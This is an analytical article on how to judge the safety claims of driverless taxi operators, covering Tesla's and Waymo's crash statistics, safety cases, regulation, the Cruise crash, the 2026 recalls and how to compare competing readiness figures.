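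Tesla's expected numbers look reasonable. Nine expected injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is 2.9 per million, a little below Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 for human drivers in Austin. In an earlier edition of Waymo's data, the benchmark for crashes that deployed the human driver's own airbags was 1.12 per million miles, and 2.07 in Austin. At those rates, human drivers would have between three and six such crashes in 3.1 million miles.

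If Tesla's record is accurate, it is good evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Drivers who average nine injury crashes over a given distance would have none about once in 8,000 times. With no injury crashes, Tesla's true rate is probably below 0.97 per million miles, a third of its human benchmark. The airbag result is weaker evidence, because human drivers would have about a 2% chance of matching it, and the upper bound on Tesla's rate is three-quarters of theirs.

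The taxis' hours and locations made the comparison easier for Tesla. The taxis had only recently extended their hours to 6 a.m. to midnight, so they missed the part of the night when people crash most. In some cities, they also served mostly quieter neighbourhoods. The summary of Tesla's report doesn't mention any adjustment for this, such as the one Waymo makes.

The summary also lists California among the places covered, although Tesla's taxis there carry safety drivers. Yet the total is about what one would expect from driverless miles alone at Tesla's pace that autumn. California may therefore contribute few miles, or the summary may be wrong.

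### Twenty-four incidents

A month after Tesla's report, Motorhead counted 24 federal crash reports from May to September on Tesla taxis with no monitor aboard. Another 19 reports involved taxis with monitors. Most of the reports on taxis without monitors don't contradict Tesla, which claimed no injuries rather than no crashes.

Some of the crashes were not Tesla's fault. EVWire describes two from the filing for mid-June to mid-July, one in Austin and one in Dallas, in which human drivers caused collisions with stationary, empty taxis. In Austin, an SUV changing lanes hit another car and then the taxi, which was waiting at a red light. But in three crashes since January, Tesla employees were driving the taxis remotely, and the fault was on Tesla's side.

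The count rose in August and September, which Motorhead describes as a surge, but the taxis were also driving much further. Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* reports that total unsupervised mileage had more than doubled in six weeks. The mileage below is approximate, because Tesla's announcements didn't fall exactly at the ends of months.

| Period in 2026 | Driverless miles | Incidents | Miles per incident |
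|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of July | 0.4 million | 9 | 45,000 |
| August | 0.6 million | 9 | 65,000 |
| September | 0.95 million | 6 | 160,000 |

On these figures, the incident rate fell by more than two-thirds. The drop is probably too large to be due to chance, although late filings could raise the September count. Better software, easier streets in the newer cities, or both could explain it.

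For the whole period, Tesla had about 12 incidents per million driverless miles. Waymo's driverless cars had about 7.4 per million in the IIHS data before the researchers screened out minor crashes. The gap may be wider than this, because Waymo had to report more trivial damage in those years. It may also be narrower, because IIHS had already discarded Waymo reports that weren't crashes, and nobody has done the same for Tesla. With only 24 incidents, Tesla's true rate could be from about 8 to 18. This is weak evidence that Tesla's taxis make contact with things more often than Waymo's did.

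### Eight Cybercab crashes

By mid-November the federal data included eight crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seater. Four involved driverless taxis in Austin, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The other four involved test cars with steering wheels, pedals and human supervisors, in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah, so they should not count towards the driverless record.

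The reports range from hitting a pothole at 5 mph to a collision with a passenger car in Florida at 53 mph, for which Tesla listed injuries as unknown. In one, a Cybercab crossed a pavement and drove off the kerb at 3 mph. In another, a driver hit a Cybercab from behind in traffic. A photograph from Philadelphia in October shows a Cybercab missing its whole door panel, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*, could not establish who was at fault. Tesla has no permit to run taxis in Philadelphia.

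NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says that Tesla started the service with a small number of cars, but without their mileage nobody can tell whether four driverless crashes in roughly the first two months is a high rate. Loynds also reports that every remote takeover mentioned in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is bound to be true because a takeover that goes well doesn't produce a crash report.

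### No injuries, or one?

One of the 24 driverless incidents conflicts with Tesla's claim. Motorhead says it caused an injury that required hospital treatment. The filings run only to September, so the incident falls within the period Tesla's report covers.

The crash Motorhead describes may have involved a Cybercab. Loynds describes a Cybercab crash in Austin at 5 mph that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital, but doesn't say whether anyone was supervising the car. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says that both Cybercab crashes with injuries happened during higher-speed tests with a driver aboard, and that none of the driverless Cybercab crashes happened above about 5 mph. If Webtekno is right, either Motorhead's crash involved a Model Y taxi or Motorhead counted a test car as driverless.

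Tesla may also have used a narrower definition, such as injuries to its own passengers or injuries that its software caused. Or it may have learned of the injury later, as has happened before. Gioino notes that Tesla first reported a crash in July 2025 as property damage only, then amended the report to say that someone had gone to hospital. Tesla could resolve the conflict by publishing its definition of an injury and the federal report numbers of the crashes it considered.

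One injury crash would not overturn the statistical result. With one in 3.1 million miles, Tesla's true rate would probably be below 1.5 per million miles, about half its human benchmark. That figure is also slightly below half of Waymo's human rate for Austin, where the halving is a rough allowance for quieter streets. The more serious doubt is about how Tesla counts injury crashes. A single one would end its record of zero, and a company that wants to keep such a record has an incentive to choose a definition that excludes the crash that would end it.

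### Does Tesla still hide its crash descriptions?

Until May 2026, Tesla asked NHTSA to redact the written description in every Robotaxi crash report as confidential business information. Outsiders could see, for example, that a Tesla had hit a fixed object at 17 mph, but not what the object was or why the car hit it. Autoblog's *Tesla Robotaxi Faces Fresh Safety Concerns After 5 New Crashes* noted that Waymo and Zoox often gave more detail.

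Tesla then began disclosing descriptions of its crashes. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), a TechCrunch report, found descriptions for all 17 crashes that the company had recorded by then, but TechCrunch could not explain the change. Tesla has continued to do so for at least some later crashes, since Motorhead used descriptions from the November data to identify crashes with remote drivers.

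These descriptions revealed the remote-driving crashes and showed that other drivers had caused some of the collisions. *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, published by the Tesla accessory seller BASENOR, calls the first 17 crashes an encouraging start because there was only one hospital case and other drivers were often to blame. However, all the cars in those crashes had a monitor.

Unlike Waymo, Tesla still doesn't regularly publish its driverless miles by city. Without those figures, an outsider might divide the crash count by the 10 million "autonomous" miles that Kothari could not break down, which could make the taxis look several times safer than they are.

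### What the other developers publish

Zoox and Aurora, like Waymo and Tesla, must file federal crash reports for their driving in the United States. Zoox must now also report the miles it drives in California, but not in Las Vegas, its other main location, so outsiders can't calculate its overall crash rate.

Guessing a company's mileage from the size of its fleet doesn't work well. Suppose Zoox's 50 or so vehicles had ten crashes in a year. If each drove as far as a Waymo taxi, the rate would be about 3 crashes per million miles. If each drove only as far as a Tesla taxi did in that company's best week, the rate would be about 7. The human benchmark is 4 or 5, so the same ten crashes could make Zoox look better or worse than human drivers.

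Aurora announces its driverless mileage, but it had reached only 100,000 miles by October 2025. Even with no crashes over that distance, the true rate could still be 30 crashes per million miles. Aurora's heavy trucks also need a different benchmark from robotaxis, because they spend most of each trip on freeways and do far more damage in a collision.

The Chinese company Baidu said in late 2025 that its Apollo Go service had driven more than 140 million km (about 87 million miles) with nobody at the wheel. That is enough distance to compare injury crash rates, but American reporting rules don't cover driving in China, and Chinese regulators publish no comparable database of individual crashes. Pony.ai and WeRide regularly announce fleet sizes and new cities, but a crash rate can't be calculated from those announcements either.

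Any claim by these companies to be several times safer therefore depends on which crashes they count and which benchmark they choose. An outsider could calculate injury crashes per driverless mile for all of them if each published its miles by city and month, along with every crash above a common threshold. So far only Waymo publishes enough data for others to repeat the whole calculation.

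## What should a safety case contain, and what have failures after launch revealed?

Before a launch or a software update, a developer has no crash record for the new service, so it needs other grounds for its decision. Many developers use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each of the narrowest. For example, "the car is acceptably safe in Phoenix" is too broad to test directly, but it can be divided into claims that engineers can test, such as that the brakes still work when one computer loses power.

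### One branch of a case

Suppose a developer claims that its taxi will stop safely if the main lidar fails at 65 mph on a freeway at night. The car takes 0.2 seconds to notice the fault, then brakes gently, at 3 m/s², so that the traffic behind can react. It travels about 6 metres before braking and 141 metres while braking. Its other sensors must therefore detect an obstacle 147 metres ahead.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
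|---|---|---|
| The car notices the fault within 0.2 seconds | Engineers disconnect the lidar repeatedly during tests | The lidar freezes and keeps sending an old picture |
| The other sensors detect an obstacle at 147 metres | Night tests on a closed track | Rain, or a dark object on the road |
| The brakes and steering still work | Tests that cut each power supply in turn | A wire that the lidar and brakes share |
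| The car finds a safe place to stop | Simulated breakdowns along the whole route | Roadworks on the shoulder |

The argument connects these claims and explains why they are enough. If the track tests showed that the other sensors could detect a dark car at only 120 metres, the branch would fail. The developer could then fit better sensors, or restrict the operational design domain by limiting the taxi to 55 mph at night, a speed at which it would need only 106 metres.

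A safety case that considers only broken sensors would miss faults in the car's own diagnostic system. In October 2021 a test car from the Chinese developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign in California. An account quoted by the California Assembly Transportation Committee traces the crash to tiny rounding differences in the car's calculations, which a diagnostic check could wrongly flag as errors in the car's position. The driving software shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

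### UL 4600 and Waymo's criteria

UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover. It lists hazards and common mistakes for the developer to address and calls for an independent assessment, but sets no maximum crash rate, minimum mileage or required set of sensors. It also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the cars are on the road. In the lidar example, one indicator could be the share of real faults that cars took more than 0.2 seconds to detect.

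A developer could follow UL 4600 closely and still accept more risk than the public would like, because the standard is mainly about whether the safety argument is complete and well supported.

Waymo requires a release to be free of "unreasonable risk". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) notes that the same principle underlies two leading approaches to vehicle safety. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip. SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality") covers cases where nothing has broken but the system misjudges the road.

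In 2025 Waymo published approval guidelines with 12 criteria for a new software release. They include collision-avoidance tests, the predicted rate of collisions, the risk of severe crashes, compliance with traffic rules, cybersecurity, and how often the cars get in other people's way. Waymo doesn't publish the thresholds it applies, so outsiders don't know which results would stop a release. The company's safety committees make the final decision using their judgement. According to the 2020 paper, Waymo also monitors its cars after launch to check whether they meet the metrics on which it based its approval.

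### What Aurora and Tesla have published

Aurora, the truck developer, has made more of its argument public. Its framework, which it released in 2021, starts from the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads and divides it into five:

- the vehicle is *proficient*, meaning safe in normal driving;
- it is *fail-safe* when something breaks;
- the company is *continuously improving*, by finding and resolving safety problems;
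- the vehicle is *resilient* to misuse and unavoidable events;
- the company is *trustworthy*.

The lidar example would belong under "fail-safe" in Aurora's framework. Aurora said in 2025 that it had completed the safety case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. Readers can check whether the framework leaves out an important kind of hazard, but Aurora has not published most of the evidence. Waymo publishes far more of its results than Aurora does, but much less of the structure of its argument.

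Tesla's published crash figures and European studies don't explain why Robotaxi should be safe when a camera fails, or which result would make Tesla put monitors back in the cars. Tesla may well have such an argument internally. It would need one to get a driverless permit in California, which now requires a safety case.

### Why the developer shouldn't be the only reader

The people who build a system know it best, but they also choose which hazards to consider and usually want to launch. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire and had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, had also failed to check the work properly. An outside reviewer is therefore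 useful only with enough time and access to check the case and the authority to reject it.

In early 2025, Zoox and its regulator, NHTSA, disagreed about what counts as unreasonable risk after Zoox's cars braked hard unexpectedly. In a chronology that NHTSA published, Zoox said its preliminary view was that neither of two issues was a defect, because the situations were rare and the likely harm was slight. It decided to issue a recall that March "in light of NHTSA's position". NHTSA may have been too cautious, but Zoox had to defend its reasoning to a regulator with no stake in the launch.

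### What permission to launch proves

California requires companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company with light vehicles must drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in little more than two hours. Even if a car had no crashes in 50,000 miles, its true crash rate could be as high as 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate for injury crashes in Waymo's cities. Meeting the mileage requirement is therefore very little evidence of safety, though the rule does exclude complete beginners.

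The safety case must provide most of the evidence that a vehicle is safe. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, explains that it must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV will evaluate its substance and may consult outside experts. Companies objected that the requirement was broader than UL 4600's definition of a safety case, but the DMV kept it. A long-standing federal scheme invites companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, but these tend to be high-level, and NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them.

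California's new rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so a new deployment permit shows that officials were satisfied with the evidence, but not how much risk they accepted. Waymo got its permit before these rules. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

Texas relies much more on companies' own statements. Since May 2026, a 2025 law has required companies to get state authorisation before running commercial vehicles without a human driver. A company has to state, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the automation fails. The state can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the cars endanger the public, but it sets no minimum test mileage and doesn't ask for a safety case like California's. A launch in Texas therefore mostly shows that the company was confident enough to make those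 statements and accept the consequences. Tesla removed its first Austin monitors before the authorisation requirement took effect.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its standard on driving ability, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than requiring them to match the average human driver, but no crash rate exists for careful and competent drivers.

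A developer can get round this by simulating an attentive driver. In a 2022 study of reconstructed fatal crashes, Waymo's model of such a driver avoided 10 of 16 simulated collisions (62.5%), and its driving software avoided 12 (75%). The British government planned to bring the Act's full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to issue permits for pilot taxi services before then. An early launch in London would therefore not show that a car had passed the Act's full test.

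Many countries, including Britain and the EU's members, use United Nations rules to approve vehicles. An existing regulation covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. In January 2026 a UN working group agreed draft rules for automated driving in general and sent them to its parent forum for a vote due in June. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of the company's safety management, physical tests and monitoring after launch. Each country would still decide where driverless cars could operate.

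### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but ran her over before it stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

The DMV had already persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, after the company's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. These incidents came days after Cruise received permission to expand.

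The day after the October crash, Cruise's staff met state and federal officials and showed them a video. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and it learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the results in January 2024. The lawyers found that staff had meant to play the full video, but that poor internet connections had interfered in some of the meetings. Nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no plan to deceive them. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid $500,000. It also paid NHTSA a $1.5 million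 penalty.

The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's behaviour for the same inquiry. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It had also lost track of the pedestrian, although one camera was still capturing her legs. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that something was wrong and not driven on.

The hit-and-run driver caused the first impact, and the taxi had little time to avoid the second. The dragging, however, was a failure of capability, specifically of fallback. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but the software did it without having located the pedestrian. This behaviour would have satisfied a branch of a safety case that ended at "the car pulls over after a collision".

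Cruise changed the software and recalled 950 cars in November 2023, but it never got its driverless permit back. Its incomplete disclosure of the crash made the damage much worse, because a regulator that can't trust a company's account of one crash has little reason to trust its safety case.

Zoox later found a related weakness. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a Zoox vehicle that had stopped or was barely moving could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. Zoox said this would happen only in rare situations, and that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. It issued the recall 19 months after the Cruise crash had made the hazard widely known, so an outside reader of Zoox's safety case could reasonably have asked about it earlier.

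### School buses and the limits of a fix

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but from September 2025 some moved off again too soon. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses, and that an August software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then wrongly identified some cars as being in the bus's way, so they drove on to clear the road.

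The update therefore made the cars worse at waiting for school buses, which they could already do. Waymo traced 12 traffic citations to the fault, changed the software in November, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. No car had hit anyone. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, which suggests that it judges unreasonable risk partly by comparison with human drivers.

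Austin's school district had counted 19 violations. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at school-bus times, as the district had requested. Pausing for a few hours a day would have reduced the service, but it would have removed most of the risk while engineers worked on the software. By keeping the cars running, Waymo made a choice about their operating domain and how much risk to accept.

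Another violation, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin and sent remote staff a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus. The software stopped correctly, so the main fault lay in remote support, though better software would not have needed remote help. Because the agent was in Michigan, the case also weakens the suggestion that overseas staff are the main problem.

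In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March. Both statements can be true if later changes solved what the first fix did not. But schools were closed for part of that time, and violations may have gone unrecorded.

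NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. If so, the car braked well. Whether it should have been going more slowly outside a school is a harder question, and the answer depends on the accepted level of risk as much as on the car's capability.

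### Stalled cars in San Francisco

During the power cut that disabled San Francisco's traffic signals on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive.

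Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent. So many cars sent requests at once that the agents fell behind. If all 70 agents on duty in early 2026 had worked only on San Francisco, each would have had about 23 of these long stops to handle. Even if Waymo published its requests per mile for an average day, that figure would not have revealed this problem.

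Remote support was the main problem, because Waymo had not arranged enough help for hundreds of cars needing it at once. The software also contributed, because its confidence was too low in a situation it could often handle. A safety case should test whether remote support would be sufficient during a citywide failure. Waymo has since updated its cars to recognise blackouts better, and since July 2026 California has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

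### The recalls of 2026

Most recalls of driverless cars don't involve a trip to a garage, because the operator owns the cars and can change their software or restrict where they drive.

| Recall | Vehicles | What went wrong | Remedy | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May | 3,791 | Cars might slow but not stop for floods on faster roads | Restrictions by weather and place while Waymo developed a fix | Capability and domain |
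| Waymo, June | 3,871 | Cars drove into freeway construction zones | New software and better information about closures | Capability |
| Zoox, July | 105 | A car might not detect heavy smoke at an emergency | New software | Capability |
| Waymo, November | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until Waymo has a fix | Capability and domain |
| Waymo, November | 4,488 | Cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals | New software | Capability |

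In all five cases the sensors and computers apparently worked as designed, but the software misjudged the scene. Testing what happens when a lidar fails would not have found any of these problems.

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep, slowed down, and drove in anyway. The sensors had found the hazard, so the error was in deciding how to respond. Waymo immediately narrowed its operating domain to exclude places and weather in which cars might meet such floods, which made the service safer but did not improve the software.

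The Zoox recall also followed a single event. In June an empty car entered a fire scene that was hidden by smoke and had no cones around it. The car braked hard, then reversed out with guidance from remote staff. Zoox reported the event to NHTSA within five days, as its federal exemption required, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox had recalled 332 vehicles the previous December for crossing lane lines near junctions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*.

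Waymo's freeway problem is more serious because it recurred. In six events in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put new measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these events to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June, and started returning to freeways nine days later.

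The new software did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, when cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past police who were slowing traffic on another freeway and briefly drove on to the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents.

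The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Later that month it issued both November recalls (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). It had already fixed the hand-signal problem, but at the end of November it still had no fix for closed lanes.

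The ban is an example of California's new enforcement powers. Under the old rules the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it had to negotiate with Cruise over the size of its fleet. The DMV can now remove one type of road from a company's domain and let the rest of the service continue. The smaller domain here is good evidence of a limit in capability, because Waymo had the permits, cars and customers to stay on the freeways.

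These failures also lend some support to Musk's warning that cars with detailed maps struggle when the road changes. But Waymo blamed recognition and priorities, not its maps, and a car without a map would have had to understand the same cones and signs. There were 13 known entries in April and May and 11 in October and early November. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the June software reduced the problem, because Waymo hasn't published how many construction zones its cars passed correctly.

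Waymo's long list of recalls doesn't prove that its cars are worse than its rivals'. Waymo drives far more miles than Zoox or Tesla's taxis, so its cars encounter more unusual situations, and the filings describe their mistakes in useful detail. The repeated freeway incidents are stronger evidence against Waymo, because it had already identified the problem, said it had a remedy, and put the cars back on the road.

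### Investigations of Tesla

The main federal investigations of Tesla's software concern cars with an owner at the wheel. In October 2025 NHTSA began examining about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. In March 2026 it extended its earlier investigation of crashes in glare, fog and dust to about 3.2 million cars and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall.

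If Full Self-Driving runs a red light, both the software and the supervision that Tesla relies on in a Level 2 car have failed. The visibility investigation is more relevant to Robotaxi because it concerns whether the software can recognise when it can't see well enough. An owner can take over in thick fog, but an unsupervised taxi has to notice the problem and stop by itself, much like the car with the failed lidar.

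Robotaxi's clearest faults so far are in remote support and disclosure. The software had usually got stuck before the remote-driving crashes, so its capability was probably a factor too. Tesla kept its crash descriptions from the public until May 2026. NHTSA had received the reports, so this differed from Cruise's omission. But until then, outsiders could not have known to ask Tesla how it trained its remote drivers or what safeguards kept them from crashing.

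## How can an outsider compare two claims of readiness?

Tesla says that cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) have nine times fewer major collisions than the average American driver, a reduction of 89%. Waymo says that its taxis have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Tesla's percentage is higher, but the two companies count different kinds of crash, so the percentages alone don't show whose software is safer. An outsider should start by writing out both claims in full.

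| | Tesla's claim | Waymo's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Software and vehicle | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in customers' cars | All the software releases in Waymo's driverless taxis |
| Domain | Almost any road in North America | City streets in five metropolitan areas |
| Human help | The owner supervises every mile | Nobody at the wheel; remote staff give advice |
| Miles | Billions | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
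| Outcome | An airbag or similar restraint deploys in the Tesla | The crash injures anyone |
| Benchmark | Tesla's estimate of the national average | Human drivers in the same counties, weighted towards Waymo's streets |

The two claims differ in every row, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But Waymo also publishes a figure for crashes that deploy an airbag in its own car, which is close to Tesla's definition of a major collision. Waymo's rate of these crashes is 95% below the human benchmark, or about 22 times lower. This puts Waymo ahead when similar outcomes are compared, even though its cars had no supervisor. The benchmarks still differ, so the size of the gap means little.

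It is best to compare claims in their original form, because press reports can change them. Quartz compared Waymo's taxis with human drivers "traveling identical routes during the same timeframe", but Waymo's benchmark matches the areas driven rather than the exact routes.

### Four questions to ask of the figure

An outsider can check who counted the crashes. A company knows more about its crashes than anyone else, but it benefits from a low count. The best protection is an outside count, and the next best is enough data for someone else to repeat the calculation. Waymo lists the federal report number of every crash in each category, so a sceptic can look up the reports.

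An outsider can check what each company left out, which might include minor crashes, miles with a supervisor, or a bad month. Some omissions are reasonable, such as Waymo's exclusion of its legally parked cars.

One way to compare two claims is to check whether each figure could have come out badly. In July, Tesla cited 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton. If "notable" meant an injury crash, a system with Waymo's overall injury crash rate would have a 78% chance of a clean record over that distance, and a system with the rate of human drivers in Austin would have a 29% chance. The record is 2.7 times as likely from the safer system, so someone who had thought Tesla's system equally likely to be either kind should become 73% confident that it is the safer one. But if Tesla could decide afterwards which incidents were notable, it might have announced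 a zero in either case. If so, the announcement would be no evidence, and that person should stay at 50%.

A crash rate is evidence only about the software and roads it was measured on. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, so its good results on city streets didn't show whether its cars could handle the closed freeway lanes that led to its November recall.

### Which evidence deserves the most weight

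This ranking is for judging whether a system is safe with nobody aboard:

| Rank | Evidence | What it can support | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outside study of driverless crashes against a matched benchmark | How safe the service was on the streets it served | No supervisor hides failures, and the company doesn't do the counting |
| 2 | A company's driverless crash rate that others can recalculate | The same, with more doubt about the method | The company chose the method, but outsiders can find its errors |
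| 3 | Recalls, investigations and detailed crash reports | That a particular fault exists, and sometimes that a fix failed | Companies must file them even when they are embarrassing, but they rarely show how often a fault occurs |
| 4 | A company's driverless crash count under its own definitions | A rough upper limit on the crash rate | Outsiders can't check what the company excluded |
| 5 | Safety cases, simulations and track tests | How the system should handle known hazards | They can come before a launch, but they cover only the hazards that someone thought to include |
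| 6 | Driverless mileage with no crash data | The size of the service and the operator's confidence | The cars did drive alone, but the total doesn't show what went wrong |
| 7 | Supervised crash rates and disengagements | The safety of car and supervisor together, or one company's progress | The supervisor prevents an unknown share of crashes |
| 8 | Demonstrations and announced dates | That a trip is possible, or what a company hopes to do | The company chooses which attempt to show, and a date is only a plan |

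The amount of evidence matters as well as its rank. The IIHS study ranks above Waymo's own data, but its Austin result is based on two crashes in 0.6 million miles. Waymo's later Austin figures cover 21 million miles and are more informative about the city. Low-ranked evidence can also be right for a different question. Mileage, for example, is the best measure of which company runs the larger service.

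### "It was never a real contest"

In October 2026 a chart circulated showing Tesla passing Waymo in driverless miles per week in Austin. Jason Scharf posted it on X and suggested that "the battle for Autonomous Austin might already be over". Elon Musk replied, "It was never a real contest." Lambert traced the chart to Robotaxi Tracker, a community project.

The full claim is that Tesla's taxis drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no monitor aboard in the week ending 18 October 2026, while Waymo's averaged about 406,000 a week from April to June. It doesn't include outcomes, such as crashes, or a benchmark for safety.

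Both companies counted their own miles. An April version of Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology* describes a model that estimated Tesla's Austin mileage from company announcements and volunteers' sightings of cars. By October, according to Lambert, the chart drew on Tesla's weekly safety report and Waymo's quarterly data. Anyone can reproduce the Waymo figure from the company's reported Austin totals, which were 15.789 million miles at the end of March and 21.064 million at the end of June. The difference, divided by 13 weeks, is about 406,000 miles a week.

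The dates favour Tesla, because its figure is for its best week so far, while Waymo's is an average from a period that had ended almost four months earlier. Tesla's Austin mileage had risen 30% from about 337,000 the week before, when the same chart would have shown Waymo ahead. Waymo would still have been ahead in October if its Austin mileage had grown by 8% since the spring. Its national fleet grew by about a third between February and October, but Waymo hasn't said how many of the new cars went to Austin. It publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so its October driving should appear around March 2027, as part of a three-month total.

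Choosing Austin for the comparison favours Tesla even more. Nationally, Tesla drove 558,000 miles in its best week, while Waymo averaged 3.90 million a week, about seven times as many. If Tesla's Austin and national figures come from the same week, Austin accounted for 78% of its driverless miles, compared with about 10% of Waymo's. Waymo drove about 1.18 million miles a week in the Bay Area. Waymo's national total also appears to leave out newer cities such as Dallas and Houston, because it equals the sum of the mileage listed for five metropolitan areas. The national comparison therefore probably understates Waymo's lead.

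The chart does support a claim about scale. By October, Tesla's driverless service in Austin was about as large as Waymo's had been in the spring. At the start of the year, Tesla had only a few cars there without monitors.

But the chart is not evidence that Tesla's cars are safer or more capable. A company can double its mileage by doubling its fleet, without improving its software. The chart doesn't show how often either system fails or how much human help it gets.

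A meaningful safety comparison between Waymo and Tesla in Austin would use injury crashes. Waymo's rate there is 0.52 per million miles. If Tesla's true rate were twice that, Tesla would have to drive about 18 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about 40 weeks at 438,000 miles a week. The actual time would be longer, because Waymo's rate is based on only 11 crashes and is itself uncertain.

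### Tesla's 10 million miles

Tesla's 2 December announcement of 10 million "autonomous" miles leaves even more unspecified, since Kothari could not tell which miles it counted. A Chinese news brief, 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026), used a term that literally means "driverless", but Chinese speakers also use it for self-driving in general, so the brief doesn't establish which miles Tesla counted.

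When Tesla announced its first million miles in September, it called them "unsupervised", Electrek reported. The December claim omits that word, which would have made its meaning clear, and the change is a reason for doubt.

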